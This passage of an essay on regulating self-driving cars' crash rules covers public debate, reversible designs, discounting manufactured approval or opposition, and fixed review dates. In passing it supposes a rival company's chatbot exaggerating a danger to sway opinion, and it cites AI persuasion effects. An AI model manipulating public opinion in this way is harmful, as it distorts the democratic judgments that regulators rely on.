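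Some companies can't afford a long public debate, and a rival that skips it may reach the market first. A regulator could remove this disadvantage by requiring a debate from all companies whose products impose risks on people who haven't chosen them. Even a good debate would leave some people unpersuaded, and they would need a way to challenge the rule later.

Van de Poel recommends flexible designs because a technology that reflects our best current knowledge may prove unacceptable once we have more experience with it. This is one reason to make the rules for AI decisions reversible. Carmakers, for example, can change a crash rule with a software update if they keep the rule separate from the rest of the program.

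Changing the software doesn't undo everything the old rule did. It won't bring back people who died under it, and hospitals that relied on a program for ten years may no longer have staff who can allocate kidneys without it. People's expectations may also have changed. Van de Poel says the spread of the contraceptive pill led people to see pregnancy as something they could plan, so more women chose abortion when a pregnancy was unintended. He thinks this may be why the abortion rate barely fell, although doctors had hoped the pill would reduce it. A woman who stopped taking the pill would still live in a society that expected her to plan her pregnancies.

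Regulators could also discount any support that the product itself produced. In the example of the two cities, living with the cars raised approval by 15 points. It would be wrong to subtract all 15, because some people may have changed their minds for good reasons. For example, pedestrians who feared the cars wouldn't see them may have found that the cars always stopped. If regulators ignored what people learned from experience, the first poll would bind everyone permanently.

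To find out how much of the 15 points to count, the regulator could ask people why they changed their minds, show them the strongest case against the rule, and ask again several months later, since about 85% of the AI's effect in Hackenburg's experiments had faded after five to ten months. But an opinion can last out of habit rather than for good reasons, so the regulator should also look at people who bear the risk without benefiting from the product. If cyclists who never ride in the cars have come to accept the rule, convenience can't explain their change of mind.

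Regulators should discount manufactured opposition in the same way. A taxi drivers' association might spend heavily on frightening advertisements, or a rival company's chatbot might exaggerate the danger. A regulator that ignored approval manufactured by the carmaker but counted fear manufactured by its competitors would be taking sides.

Regulators will also need to review the rule at fixed intervals. If companies and their opponents can choose when to ask for a review, companies will ask after a successful advertising campaign and opponents will ask after a crash. A date set in advance prevents both, though a regulator should be able to act sooner if the cars turn out to be much more dangerous than expected. The regulator should decide beforehand how large a change in opinion would justify changing the rule, because people's answers to difficult questions vary from week to week. It could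 survey the same people several times before each review to see how much of the variation is noise.

Frequent rule changes could also break the promises that carmakers made to people who have already bought cars. A regulator could let existing cars keep their rule for a fixed period, but pedestrians would then face cars that follow different rules on the same street.

Even regular reviews may miss slow changes in moral opinion. Van de Poel cites the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that people form their values mainly before adulthood, so a society's values change largely as one generation replaces another. Other studies have found faster changes, for example after terrorist attacks. If Inglehart is mostly right, self-driving cars will have their largest effect on the moral opinions of people who grew up with them. By then every city may have the cars, leaving no similar group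 who lived without them for comparison. The regulator should therefore survey opinion and record people's reasons before the first cars go on sale.
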